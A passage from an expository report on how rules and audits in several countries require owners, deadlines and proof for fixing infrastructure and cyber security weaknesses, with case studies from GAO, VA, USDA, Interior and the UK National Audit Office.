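The manager may delegate authority for specific actions. WECC's *CIP-003-9*, the British Columbia edition of the standard, requires the record of a delegation to give the delegate's name or title, the specific actions and the date. But a delegation only gives permission. If Ruth Pellow held this post at an electricity company, she could record that Marsh may approve extra time for late software patches and still comply fully without giving anyone the job of installing them.

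NERC's current definition of the CIP Senior Manager covers only the cyber security standards, CIP-002 to CIP-011. CIP-014 requires companies to protect their most critical substations from physical attack, but it does not require them to name a manager for that work.

Part 5 is stricter about who the person can be. An airline's accountable executive must have final authority over its operations, control the money and the staff, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety performance. An airline therefore cannot comply by appointing a safety manager who depends on other departments for funds. These conditions avoid the weakness of President Clinton's National Coordinator, who had no authority over budgets.

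But an executive with that much authority is usually too senior to follow each repair. The executive must designate "sufficient" managers to monitor risk controls and report on the system, and the company must identify the levels of management that may accept a risk. For the repairs themselves, Part 5 requires only "processes to correct safety performance deficiencies". Many airlines may have a process that gives every deficiency a named owner and a deadline, but a process with neither could also satisfy the wording.

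NIS2 makes a company's management body, usually the board, responsible for cyber security. Its members must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the company breaks these rules. That gives directors a strong reason to ask about security, but it does not settle which director or engineer has to do a specific task, such as removing a shared password.

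In the UK, each government department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for how the department manages risk. The government also designates a lead department for each major national risk. Naming a department instead of a person has the same weakness as entering "Operations" in the pumping station's risk register.

### Someone for each fix

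The offshore rule has the clearest requirement to name an individual. An outside auditor examines the operator's safety management system within two years of its introduction and every three years after that. The operator must then send BSEE a corrective action plan within 60 days of the end of the audit. The plan "must include the name and job title of the personnel responsible" for correcting the deficiencies. The pumping station's register also lists both a person and a post. BSEE repeats the requirement in its guidance to operators.

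The requirement applies only to deficiencies that an audit identifies. Suppose an operator's own hazard analysis recommends a second shut-off valve. Under the rule, the operator "should" make sure that such recommendations are resolved and the resolution documented, but it doesn't have to name a person responsible. If an auditor later finds that the operator has been ignoring its hazard analyses, the operator must name someone to correct that failure, but the valve may have been missing for three years by then.

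The rule also doesn't require the person named to have any particular authority. In the eCFR text, "personnel" includes contracted workers, so an operator could apparently name a contractor's engineer who can't approve any spending. In risk-register terms, the rule requires an action owner but not a risk owner. The operator must separately appoint management representatives for the whole programme, but the plan doesn't have to link each deficiency to one of them.

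An EU regulation of October 2024 goes further in one respect, because it requires companies to set owners and dates as a direct result of the risk assessment, even if no auditor has found a problem. It applies to cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, social networks and several other kinds of digital provider. They must analyse threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact, choose measures to treat the risks, and identify who is responsible for carrying out those measures and when. The word "who" probably allows a company to name a post instead of a person. The company's management, or people with the authority to manage risks, must also accept any remaining risk.

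US federal agencies have a more detailed form to fill in, but they don't have to name a person as responsible. OMB described the form, called a plan of action and milestones, in a memorandum of October 2001. It has a row for each weakness, which lists the resources needed, a scheduled completion date, dated milestones and the office or organisation that the head of the agency will hold responsible. An agency can name an individual instead, and that would be better practice.

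The Orange Book covers nearly everything a good register entry needs. Under it, an organisation should specify the proposed actions, who is accountable and responsible for them, the resources, and when it expects the work to start and finish. The guide uses the word "should", and departments apply it on a "comply or explain" basis. A department that leaves out the owners has therefore not broken a law, but it has departed from good practice and may have to explain itself.

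The chemical rule doesn't require an employer to name an owner for each fix, which is odd given how much else it requires them to record. The employer must record the name of anyone who inspects a relief valve, along with the date, the valve's serial number and the result. If a hazard analysis recommends a larger valve, the employer must schedule the replacement but need not record who will do it.

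### Dates for fixes and dates for paperwork

The chemical rule is much better on dates. After a hazard analysis, the employer must document the actions it will take, schedule their completion and finish them "as soon as possible". This usually means within one to two years, according to the Louisiana Law Blog, a law firm's site that quotes OSHA's guidance, though OSHA accepts that unusual cases take longer. The employer chooses the dates, so a long schedule is not automatically a breach, but an inspector can ask the employer to justify taking four years over a simple job.

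For some problems, the deadline is an event rather than a calendar date. An employer must resolve or implement the recommendations from a new plant's hazard analysis before the plant starts up. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct it before using it again, or take other measures that keep the plant safe until the repair. Such a deadline may be more effective than a date, which a manager can easily postpone, because a plant that cannot start up earns nothing.

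CIP-010 requires electricity companies to look for weaknesses in their more important control systems at least every 15 months. They must then document an action plan, the planned date for completing it and the status of each item. The planned date applies to the whole plan, not to each item, so a company with forty weaknesses could set one date eighteen months away and leave the most dangerous weakness until the last week. CIP-014 also requires a timeline for the improvements in a substation's security plan, but doesn't limit how long it can be.

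CIP-007, a related standard on running computer systems securely, is stricter about software patches. Within 35 days of evaluating a relevant patch, the company must install it or have a dated plan to reduce the risk in some other way. The company must meet the date in that plan unless the CIP Senior Manager or a delegate approves a revision or extension. This involves the owner of the whole programme in a particular fix when it falls behind, which is probably when a senior person can help most.

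OMB's 2001 instructions tell federal agencies not to change the original completion date for a weakness, and to record changes to milestones in a separate column. Anyone reading the entry can then see that a fix is two years late, even if it has slipped by three months every quarter and always seems to be due soon.

Part 5 and section 2013 set deadlines for the safety system and the assessment, but not for the fixes. Existing charter and air tour operators have until 28 May 2027 to set up a safety management system. Water utilities must review their assessments every five years and update their emergency response plans within six months of finishing the review.

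A water company can meet these deadlines without fixing what its assessment finds, as the pumping station example shows. If the station were in the United States and its 30,000 customers were the company's only ones, the company would have had to certify its first assessment by 30 June 2021 and the review by 30 June 2026. The assessor who found the shared password on 2 March 2026 could have been working on that review. The company could then have certified the review on time and met this part of the law while the 2019 password still worked.

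The EU directives leave most dates to the authorities. Under NIS2, a company that finds it does not comply must take corrective measures "without undue delay", and an authority can set time limits for particular measures. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a critical entity must complete a risk assessment within nine months of being notified of its status by its government. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities, so many first assessments will not be due until 2027. The directive also requires a resilience plan, but has no general requirement to set a date for each measure.

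### Proof that the work is complete

A rule can require a recommendation to be "resolved" without requiring anyone to carry it out. *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations*, a paper on hazard analysis by the consultancy Primatech, quotes guidance that OSHA considers a recommendation resolved when the employer has either adopted it or justifiably declined it. This is reasonable, because engineers sometimes recommend something unnecessary. But a plant that reports 100% of its recommendations as resolved may have carried out only some of them, and a reader would need to see why it declined the rest.

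The employer must document the resolution and keep that record for the life of the process. It must also audit its own compliance at least every three years and document that it has corrected any deficiencies. At least one person who knows the process must conduct the audit, but the eCFR text does not require that person to come from outside, so the control engineer who made a repair could apparently also confirm it.

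OMB's 2001 instructions are stricter on this point. An agency should mark a weakness as completed only when it has fully resolved it and tested the correction. That is close to the closure test at the pumping station, although the instructions do not require an independent tester. Each agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, evaluates the security programme every year and tests a representative subset of systems. The results of those evaluations are covered below under audits of the work.

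Offshore, the leader of the audit team must have no affiliation with the operator, though the other members can be the operator's own staff. After the operator submits its corrective action plan, BSEE "may verify" that the operator took the actions and that they worked, but it is not required to. An operator can therefore reach its next audit, three years later, without anyone from outside having checked the corrections.

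As an exception, an operator drilling exploratory wells in the Arctic needs an audit every year it drills, and BSEE can order it to shut down all or part of its operations if progress on the plan is unsatisfactory. Elsewhere, the subpart provides for notices of noncompliance, civil penalties and, in the worst cases, proceedings to disqualify the operator.

CIP-014 requires someone with no affiliation to the company to review its evaluation of threats and its security plan before the work is done. The company must either adopt each recommended change or record why it did not. This is a useful check on the plan, but the reviewer doesn't have to come back to see whether the company carried it out. NERC's regional bodies are responsible for checking that, and they do not examine everything every year. They have made the threat evaluations and security plans an area of focus for 2026, according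 to Mejia's *Physical Security*, an article from the regional body for Texas.

Section 2013 requires the least proof. A water utility sends the Environmental Protection Agency a certificate that identifies the utility, gives the date and states that it has completed or reviewed its assessment. The utility keeps the assessment itself. This is sensible because a collection of every water system's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, but the agency cannot tell from the certificates whether any utility has fixed anything.

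European authorities have wider powers. They can inspect companies, demand evidence and order improvements by a set date. Under NIS2, if one of the most important companies misses such a deadline, an authority can seek to have its chief executive temporarily barred from management duties. This gives a programme-level owner a personal interest in individual overdue fixes.

### What a legal text can show

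The wording of a rule determines what a regulator can insist on. BSEE can send back an offshore operator's corrective action plan if it doesn't name the people responsible. If an OSHA inspector finds a schedule with dates but no names, the plant has probably not breached the paragraph on hazard analysis, even if it is organising the work badly.

The wording of the rules can't show what companies do. A chemical plant can hardly carry out a schedule of repairs without assigning each one to somebody, and a well-run plant will have named owners whether or not OSHA requires them. An offshore operator could satisfy its rule by naming the same overworked manager for all thirty deficiencies, and might still finish fewer of its repairs than the chemical plant.

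CIP-003 states its requirements with "shall", but the lines underneath only give examples of evidence a company might show an auditor. Reading those examples as requirements makes the standard seem stricter than it is. In the WECC edition, one example is a dated document naming the senior manager, but a company could prove the same thing in another way.

The version of a standard in force can differ between jurisdictions. CIP-003-9 took effect in the United States on 1 April 2026, as ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reminded companies in its region, but British Columbia's edition takes effect on 1 October 2027. FERC has already approved CIP-003-11, in an order published in the Federal Register (2026) in March 2026. It also approved eleven revised CIP standards that take effect on 1 April 2028, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter.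 A company with equipment on both sides of the border may therefore have to follow two versions of the same standard while it prepares for a third.

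## Audits of the assessments themselves

An organisation can obey a rule that requires a risk assessment and still produce one that gives little help in choosing between fixes. Auditors can detect this by examining the assessment itself before asking whether anyone acted on it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done this for ports, transport, homeland security and artificial intelligence.

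### How an auditor rates an assessment

An auditor starts with criteria, preferably ones that the organisation already had reason to follow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) audited federal assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. The auditors' criteria were six activities drawn from existing policy and guidance, including NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, and experts inside and outside GAO checked the list. The auditors then read each assessment and rated each activity as fully addressed if the assessment covered every element of it, partially addressed if it covered only some, and not addressed if it covered none.

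The middle rating is very broad. One of the six activities, identifying potential risks, has four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact (GAO's word for consequence). An assessment gets the same rating whether it covers one of them or three, so the auditors' explanation is usually more informative than the rating.

Ratings also depend on judgement. In GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025), an audit of a strategy review that DHS must carry out every four years, three analysts separately compared the documents with each legal requirement. They then discussed disagreements until they settled on a rating. Auditors also interview officials, because the reason for a gap in a document is rarely written there.

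GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2016) sets out four criteria from the National Infrastructure Protection Plan that GAO has used in other audits. A complete assessment covers threat, vulnerability and consequence for every scenario. A documented one shows what information the analysts used and how they combined it. A reproducible one would give another team comparable results. A defensible one is logically sound, has no serious errors and makes its uncertainty clear.

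An assessment can pass all these tests and still be wrong. An agency could guess that every risk has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and an auditor could still confirm that the assessment included likelihoods. "Reproducible" is close to what the National Research Council called reliable in 2010, but none of the four criteria requires comparing the estimates with what later happens.

### Seventeen assessments of AI risk

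President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave the nine federal agencies that lead on critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and required a new assessment every year. The agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure, and GAO rated them all.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Shortfall in the rest |
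|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two did so partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | 16 did so partly and one not at all; only one gave a likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None had a measure that reflected both likelihood and impact |
| Identify mitigations | 16 of 17 | One did not do so |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

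The agencies made good lists but connected them much less well. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the assessments, and many of the mitigations were sensible, such as testing AI systems before use and having a way to switch off a compromised one. But one assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping a network reliable without naming them, and another listed mitigations for attacks that use AI without linking them to the risks it had described.

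None of the 17 assessments fully identified the potential risks, so even the one that gave a likelihood must have left out a threat, a vulnerability or an impact. GAO does not say which agency wrote that assessment. GAO did not link any finding to a sector because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so an outsider cannot tell whether the water sector did better than the electricity sector.

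GAO also defines likelihood narrowly, as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting" a vulnerability. This is close to the chance that an attempt succeeds and leaves out the chance that anybody tries. An agency that followed the definition literally could therefore give a likelihood and still lack the number it needed to determine the level of risk.

The six activities did not include naming owners or setting dates. The pumping station's register entry would probably do well on every activity except the one about uses of AI, and it would get the same ratings if the company deleted Ruth Pellow's and Colin Marsh's names and both milestones. The audit therefore doesn't show whether anyone was assigned to carry out the mitigations in the 16 assessments that had them.

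### What a missing likelihood prevents

Suppose a water company faces two AI risks. Criminals could use convincing AI-written emails to trick staff into giving up a login, which would cost the company $2m. Or an AI system that controls chemical dosing could fail and close the treatment works, which would cost $20m. An assessor who knows only the impacts would rank the dosing failure first, because it would cost ten times as much.

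If the emails have a 0.2 chance of succeeding this year and the dosing system has a 0.005 chance of failing, the expected losses are $400,000 and $100,000, so the emails should come first. The dosing system is the larger risk only if its failure is more than a tenth as likely as a successful email attack. The assessor can judge that without a precise probability, but needs some estimate of likelihood.

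Without one, the assessor cannot evaluate the level of risk, and the company has no sound basis for deciding which mitigation deserves money first.

A missing likelihood may not prevent assessors from matching mitigations to risks. The summary of GAO's report says that no agency fully did this "because the level of risk was not evaluated", while the main text calls the missing evaluation only a contributing factor. The main text is more convincing, because an assessor can record without any numbers that an off switch for the dosing system addresses the dosing risk and does nothing about the emails. GAO describes the activity only as identifying which risks each mitigation is meant to address. Ten of the assessments did not do even part of this, which the lack of a likelihood does little to excuse.

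### Ninety days and an incomplete form

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. Both complaints are reasonable, and the second helps explain why likelihood in particular was hard to estimate. But an agency with little data can still rate likelihood as "low" or "high", or give a wide range.

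A third reason, gaps in DHS's guidance, fits the ratings better. Most of the agencies said they had followed the guidance and template that DHS sent them in late 2023, which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or the matching of mitigations to risks. No assessment fully addressed any of these three activities, but at least 15 of the 17 got the top rating on each of the other three. If lack of time had been the main problem, the failures would probably have been spread more evenly across the six activities.

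The audit therefore tested DHS's template at least as much as it tested the agencies that filled it in. GAO seems to have seen it this way, since its only recommendation was for DHS to quickly update its guidance and template and share them with all the lead agencies.

### The recommendation since 2024

DHS had already improved the template in August 2024. The new version included matching mitigations to uses of AI and assigning percentages or rankings to risks, but it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A DHS framework published that November addressed impact but not likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation and set 31 March 2025 as the date for further guidance. That date was odd because the agencies' second assessments were due by the end of January.

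President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before that deadline. The revocation ended the order's yearly requirement, and it is unclear whether the agencies submitted a second round of assessments.

As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation on how to assess risk as open, and its completion date had moved from 31 March 2025 to 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a pause in carrying out NSM-22 while the government reviewed its infrastructure policy under Executive Order 14239. DHS did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026 and said it would then need more time for planning.

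### Likelihood was missing before

GAO had been reporting the same gap for almost twenty years. *Risk Management* (2005), an audit of port security and other infrastructure protection, found that DHS had trouble estimating the relative likelihood of different attacks because intelligence agencies' information was of limited use for this. GAO asked the department to combine the available information with expert judgement to give each scenario a relative probability. DHS responded with a yearly classified assessment that combined threat, vulnerability and consequence for each type of attack on each sector, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

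Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS responsible for the security of airports, railways, roads and pipelines, also found the likelihood of terrorist threats hard to quantify. TSA began to score attack scenarios across all these kinds of transport in 2007 but gave up for this reason. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2009) found that TSA instead based its priorities mainly on intelligence.

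TSA reported 27 assessment activities to GAO. Fifteen provided information only about threats, and the other twelve covered vulnerability, three of them together with consequence. None covered both threat and vulnerability, so TSA could know that terrorists were interested in railways and that a particular line was poorly protected without having estimated the risk to that line. In a separate audit, GAO found that TSA had not assessed vulnerability at 87% of about 450 commercial airports.

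TSA fixed the main fault in June 2010, when it produced an assessment that combined threat, vulnerability and consequence and compared risks across aviation, mass transit, highways, freight rail and pipelines. This suggests that the earlier problem with likelihood was difficult but solvable. The assessment left out shipping and attackers who act alone. It gave high, best and low estimates for vulnerability and consequence but not for threat, which officials had found hardest to estimate.

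GAO also asked TSA for milestones for its assessment work and a "focal point" with clear responsibility for risk management. TSA cited a steering committee, which met 12 times in about two years, and GAO accepted this. These requests covered who would assess the risks and when, not who would fix a particular railway line. Still, they show that GAO can audit for owners and dates when its criteria include them.

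GAO counted five of the six recommendations as implemented by TSA, but a recommendation can get that status on limited evidence. GAO had asked TSA to work with DHS to check whether TSA's intelligence-driven approach was appropriate. GAO closed that recommendation based on statements by TSA officials and a supportive letter from DHS, dated nine months before the new assessment came out. An independent review of TSA's new method followed in 2011.

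### A model that the Coast Guard kept improving

The Coast Guard went further in fixing its risk assessment. In 2005 its tool could rank risks within one port, such as those to a ferry terminal and a fuel dock, but could not compare them with risks in another port. DHS therefore could not use it to decide which of two ports should get a security grant.

In 2006 the Coast Guard replaced the tool with the Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model, which scores attack scenarios by threat, vulnerability and consequence on the same scale at every port. By 2008 DHS was using the results, along with data on cargo and nearby military sites, to direct most of its port security grants to the highest-risk ports.

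GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) tested the new model against the national plan's four criteria and found that it generally met them. The model's main weakness was uncertainty, because Coast Guard analysts had to judge the probability of an attack and the damage it would do, and nobody had explained to users how much errors in those judgements could change the results. By September 2014 the Coast Guard had added uncertainty estimates to the model and trained analysts to interpret them.

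The Coast Guard also reported the percentage by which its work had reduced maritime risk, a measure based partly on estimates by its own experts. GAO doubted that the measure could show progress over time and asked for a range instead of a single figure. DHS's reporting system could not accept a range, so the Coast Guard put the range in a footnote to its annual report.

The one change GAO still wanted was for more outside experts to review the model periodically, much as the National Research Council had asked DHS to do for its risk models in general. In 2013 the Coast Guard decided that further outside reviews were not feasible, given the scope and cost of the checks it was already making. The model is better documented than it was, but GAO's audit does not show whether the model's rankings are right.

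### Reviews that nobody could repeat

DHS has done worse with its homeland security reviews, which a 2007 law requires every four years. The first, published in 2010, listed six threats and five global challenges but did not assess their likelihood or consequences. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2011) reports that officials said they had no well-developed method for doing so, even though DHS already had its yearly assessment of attacks on infrastructure. In October 2009, a study group drafted a method for estimating annual losses from about 100 scenarios, but it came too late for the first review. DHS then ranked 14 high-priority initiatives without using risk information.

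The second review, in 2014, improved on the first. DHS assessed the likelihood and consequences of 40 hazards, from terrorism to hurricanes, and GAO judged the work generally complete. But DHS had not recorded how it combined its analyses, and it identified some sources only as "historical record" and "subject matter expert judgment". It also defined economic loss differently for different hazards, which made the hazards hard to compare.

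DHS had ranked the hazards in classified papers, but the published review contained no ranking. Former officials said they could not agree on what counted as high, medium or low risk, and that a ranking might have implied that funding should shift. But one of the main purposes of a ranking is to help decide where money should go. Officials from all six DHS agencies that GAO interviewed said the published results had not affected their budgets or plans. At three of the six, officials did not know the separate risk documents existed.

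DHS published no review in the next cycle, and the one after that came out in April 2023, 16 months late. GAO found that DHS had met 11 of the 21 legal requirements, partly met eight and failed to meet two. DHS had again not ranked its missions by priority. It had also added a sixth mission, on crimes of exploitation, without any record of the analysis behind the choice.

By September 2024 the officials who did the review had left the policy office, and their successors told GAO that they did not know how it had been done, so a later team could not repeat the work or find any mistakes in it. The conclusions may still have been sound, since GAO read some of the underlying intelligence and risk assessments and found that they generally matched the threats in the report.

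GAO had made seven recommendations after the first two reviews, and by April 2025 DHS had implemented two. One of those two asked DHS only to examine how far it could use risk information to set priorities. The recommendations DHS did not implement included requests for a documented method and a ranking of risks. Congress has since required by law that future reviews document the risk assessment.

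The difference between the Coast Guard and the policy office may come from who needed their results. DHS used the Coast Guard's model to award grants, so a port that thought its score was wrong had a reason to complain. The homeland security reviews came out years apart and often late, and few of the people they were meant to guide relied on them. When the record of how DHS had reached its conclusions went missing, few people outside the policy office had reason to notice until GAO asked for it.

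## Audits of whether the work gets done

To check whether a weakness is gone, an auditor can test the system or read the organisation's record of the fix. US federal agencies must keep a plan of action and milestones for each known security weakness, so their record should be easy to find. Inspectors general may hire an accounting firm for their yearly evaluations. Ernst & Young, for example, conducted the audit for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance*, which covers the fiscal year ending September 2025.

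### Records without dates

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has good written instructions for its plans, which its Office of Inspector General summarises in *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026). Staff must assign individuals to each weakness, a stricter rule than OMB's, which accepts an office. They must also record the level of risk, cost, milestones and scheduled completion date. Before closing a plan, they must provide evidence that the work dealt with the weakness. Every month, somebody is supposed to review the closed plans and reopen any that lack evidence.

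The inspector general's team examined all the plans in USDA's tracking system from October 2023 to May 2025. It found that the department's agencies and offices had left out required information, including completion dates and task milestones, and had not dealt with weaknesses promptly.

Delays are also harder to notice when an entry has no deadline. If the water company had left out the September deadline for individual accounts at the pumping station, the entry would never appear on a list of overdue work, however long the shared account stayed in use.

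The inspector general gave two causes. The Chief Information Officer's office, which oversees the plans, had no controls to ensure that staff kept the records up to date. The office also said agencies lacked the resources to fix weaknesses on time, but it had not established interim measures for them. At the pumping station, one such measure would be to switch off the remote link until Colin Marsh had time to set up the new accounts. That costs very little, so a shortage of money is a much better excuse for a late permanent fix than for the lack of a temporary one.

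The public version of the report redacts the detailed figures and the two recommendations, so readers can't tell what share of the plans lacked dates or how late the fixes were. The team worked from records and interviews without visiting any sites, so it could have missed repairs that staff made but never recorded. USDA officials agreed with the finding and both recommendations, and departmental rules give them a year to act.

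### A backlog that fell by 93%

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to US veterans, reported that it cut the number of its plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025.

VA made this claim in its reply to a much less favorable audit. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025*, published in July 2026, has 19 recommendations, 17 of which repeat or modify those from the year before. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (CLA) audited 24 systems at 11 sites and in VA's cloud between April and October 2025. It found outdated software, accounts that stayed active after their users left, and outages that lasted longer than VA's recovery targets. According to MeriTalk, CLA was already reporting continuing deficiencies at VA in 2019.

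VA rejected all 19 recommendations, saying that the audit was a "snapshot in time" and that many of the recommended actions were complete or under way. CLA acknowledged that VA had improved in several areas but said that some of the controls VA cited were not in place during the audit.

In its reply, VA does not give the number of old plans before or after the cut, or explain how plans came off the count. This can happen in several ways, some of which leave the weakness unfixed.

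| How an old plan leaves the count | Is the weakness gone? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fix the weakness | Yes, unless it comes back | A new test of the system |
| An authorised official accepts the risk | No | The signature, the reason and the expiry date |
| The organisation retires the system | Yes, if the system is really off | A scan of the network |
| Staff close the plan without good evidence | Perhaps | The evidence, then a new test |
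| Staff close the plan and open a new one for the same weakness | No | The date when someone first found the weakness |

According to the previous year's audit, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the number of open plans fell 15% in a year, from 26,197 to 22,248. VA said that 99% of the closures it had reviewed had all the appropriate documents. CLA checked samples of closed plans, found several with inappropriate or insufficient support, and said its results did not show 99% compliance. VA had therefore closed some plans without showing that the weakness was gone. CLA blamed a lack of accountability among the people responsible for individual systems and of controls to make them file the evidence.

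The audit for fiscal 2025 is more favourable on this point. CLA closed its recommendations on tracking plans and on evidence for closing them, because it had not seen the problems again. (The inspector general's covering memorandum gives a different reason, better monitoring of contractors' systems and better detection of unauthorised scans. None of the six recommendations that CLA closed concerns either of these. The previous audit gave the same reason for closing two others, so the sentence may be a leftover.)

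VA's records probably improved, but the evidence is weak because CLA examined 24 systems, down from 49 the year before. In the earlier audit, CLA tested plans on 48 systems and found required details missing on two. If the problem were still as common, a random sample of 24 systems would miss it about 36% of the time.

### Accepted, missing and returning weaknesses

VA said that it had "remediated or appropriately risk accepted" 99% of its most urgent vulnerabilities in the fiscal year to date, a figure that combines fixes with accepted risks. It had identified 583 and fixed 562, or 96%, including 459 within a week, another 80 within two weeks and 23 later. Five more, on machines that VA was about to retire, went to senior managers for a decision.

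These numbers come from VA's reply, which the VA Office of Inspector General published with some sensitive details removed, and they leave 16 vulnerabilities unexplained. If VA accepted the risk of all 16, the fixes and acceptances would total 578, or 99%, which would match the claim, but VA does not give this explanation. Fixing 92% of urgent vulnerabilities within two weeks is a good record in any case. Accepting some of the rest may be sensible, but attackers can still use an accepted vulnerability, so VA should count these separately.

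A backlog can also be small because some weaknesses never enter it. CLA found in both years that VA had left some known deficiencies out of its plans. In a separate inspection, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that staff had missed VA's deadlines for multiple critical and high-risk vulnerabilities and had not written the action plans that VA requires in such cases.

Other weaknesses may return after VA fixes them. CLA's scans found vulnerabilities that had long been publicly known, including some that attackers were known to have exploited. VA objected that the age of a vulnerability does not show how long it has been on VA's network, and CLA agreed that a single scan can't establish this. CLA suggested that VA may be removing vulnerabilities faster than it updates the standard software it installs on new machines. If so, VA could fix a weakness on its existing computers, close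 the plan in good faith, and then install the same weakness on new ones.

VA also counted its plans of action among the measures that protect systems until vulnerabilities are fixed. A plan does not stop an intruder, and CLA found that the measures VA listed did not always reduce the risk from the reported vulnerabilities. VA also cited its policy of testing every system's contingency plan each year, but data CLA received for fiscal 2025 indicated that VA had not completed the test for 43% of systems.

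### A list that VA did not write

A separate list of findings gives better evidence about VA's repairs, because VA could not shorten it by leaving weaknesses out of its plans. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring an independent assessment of VA's cyber security, and VA hired MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, to do it. MITRE tested five systems whose failure could severely damage VA's work and reported 442 findings.

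GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) followed up on the findings. VA reported fixing 215 of them by October 2024 and 379, or 86%, by July 2025. The 379 included 27 of the 29 that MITRE considered high-risk. The October 2024 plan gave a completion date for each system, so readers can compare the results with those dates.

| System | Findings | Completion date in the October 2024 plan | Fixed by July 2025 |
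|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 31 December 2025 | 96 |
| 2 | 65 | 2 January 2028 | 33 |
| 3 | 107 | 30 March 2025 | 107 |
| 4 | 56 | 31 January 2025 | 47 |
| 5 | 107 | 31 December 2024 | 96 |

VA did a great deal of the work, but it finished only one of the three systems it had promised to finish before July 2025. The other two still had 20 open findings between them.

GAO reviewed VA's tracking data, judged it reliable enough to use, and did not retest the systems. It found that two high-risk vulnerabilities had stayed open for 17 to 21 months, although VA's policy allows 60 days. In March 2025, one high-risk vulnerability was 15 months past its planned completion date, which VA had not updated. VA had also neither fixed nor written a plan for seven high-risk or moderate-risk vulnerabilities more than a year after MITRE reported them. By July, it had either fixed or written a plan for each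 of the seven.

Some of these lapses date from the same year that CLA saw no problem with how VA tracked its plans. The two sets of auditors may have looked at different systems, which is another reason not to infer too much from CLA's closed recommendations.

MITRE's findings suggest that the 93% reflects more than record cleanup. VA reported fixing 164 findings on five systems in nine months, so it is probably fixing many weaknesses elsewhere. But Congress, MITRE and GAO were all watching those five systems, and most of VA's other systems get much less attention. The 93% most likely reflects a mixture of real fixes, accepted risks and some closures on weak evidence. VA could settle this by publishing how many plans it removed from the count in each way and letting an outsider retest a sample.

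### How a date moves

MITRE also reported 11 broader problem areas in VA's security programme, and VA planned 55 actions to deal with them. By July 2025 it had completed 20. VA's date for finishing the work on vulnerable medical devices had moved from 30 September 2025 to May 2027, and the date for cyber protection had moved from 30 June 2025 to "fiscal year 2026". GAO counted delays in three areas, but its tables also show a one-year delay in a fourth, cyber detection. VA's explanations included staff cuts, unfinished modernisation projects and pending decisions.

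Moving a deadline is often the honest thing to do. A hospital that knows its devices will stay vulnerable until May 2027 can take precautions that it might not take if the plan still listed a fix for 2025. But the original deadline has to stay on the record so that people can see how late the work is.

The Department of the Interior's *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, a table from 2026, lists 308 recommendations from GAO and the department's own inspector general that had been open for more than a year. They cover all of the department's work, from schools to oil leases, and few of those near the top of the list concern dangerous systems. Many of the recommendations have a target date of "TBD", with the note "The Department is re-baselining the target date and approach."

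A 2011 GAO recommendation about measuring oil and gas has no target date, and neither does a recommendation that Interior track whether tribal organisations carry out their own corrective action plans on time. The table lists only current target dates, so a reader can't see how many times Interior has reset a date. OMB avoids this problem for cyber weaknesses by telling agencies not to change the original date.

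Resetting dates can also improve an organisation's score. Interior holds its managers to a goal of closing 85% of the recommendations due in the current fiscal year. Suppose 100 are due and managers close 70. If they move 20 of the unfinished ones to a later year, they have closed 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and meet the goal without doing any more work. This works only if the department counts by current dates instead of original ones. Nothing in the table suggests that Interior resets dates for this reason, but such a goal should use the original dates.

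Interior and its auditors also disagree about 16 of the 308 recommendations, which Interior considers closed and the auditors do not. In one of the 16, the auditors asked for options to help Alaska Native villages get federal assistance against environmental threats. Interior sent documents to GAO to show that it had done this, and it plans nothing further. Interior may well be right about some of the 16, but they stay on the list because it does not decide on its own whether its work is complete.

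### Plans without money or an owner

A fix can have a deadline but lack the money to meet it. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, states that government departments were using at least 228 ageing "legacy" IT systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. NIK, Poland's state audit office, quotes the report's finding that departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228 systems, or 53%.

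Some of those 120 systems may have had partly funded plans. The other 108 had fully funded plans, but that doesn't mean the systems were fixed. The figure is still more useful than a count of plans, because a plan without money is unlikely to meet its deadline.

The government announced £2.6 billion for cyber security in 2021 and allocated £1.3 billion of it to departments, partly to fix legacy systems. But after January 2023 some departments cut their cyber programmes heavily to pay for other priorities. That may have been right for departments with more urgent problems, but any deadline that depended on the original budget should have changed too. The government had aimed to make its critical functions resilient to cyber attack by 2025, and in January of that year the National Audit Office concluded that the government would miss this target.

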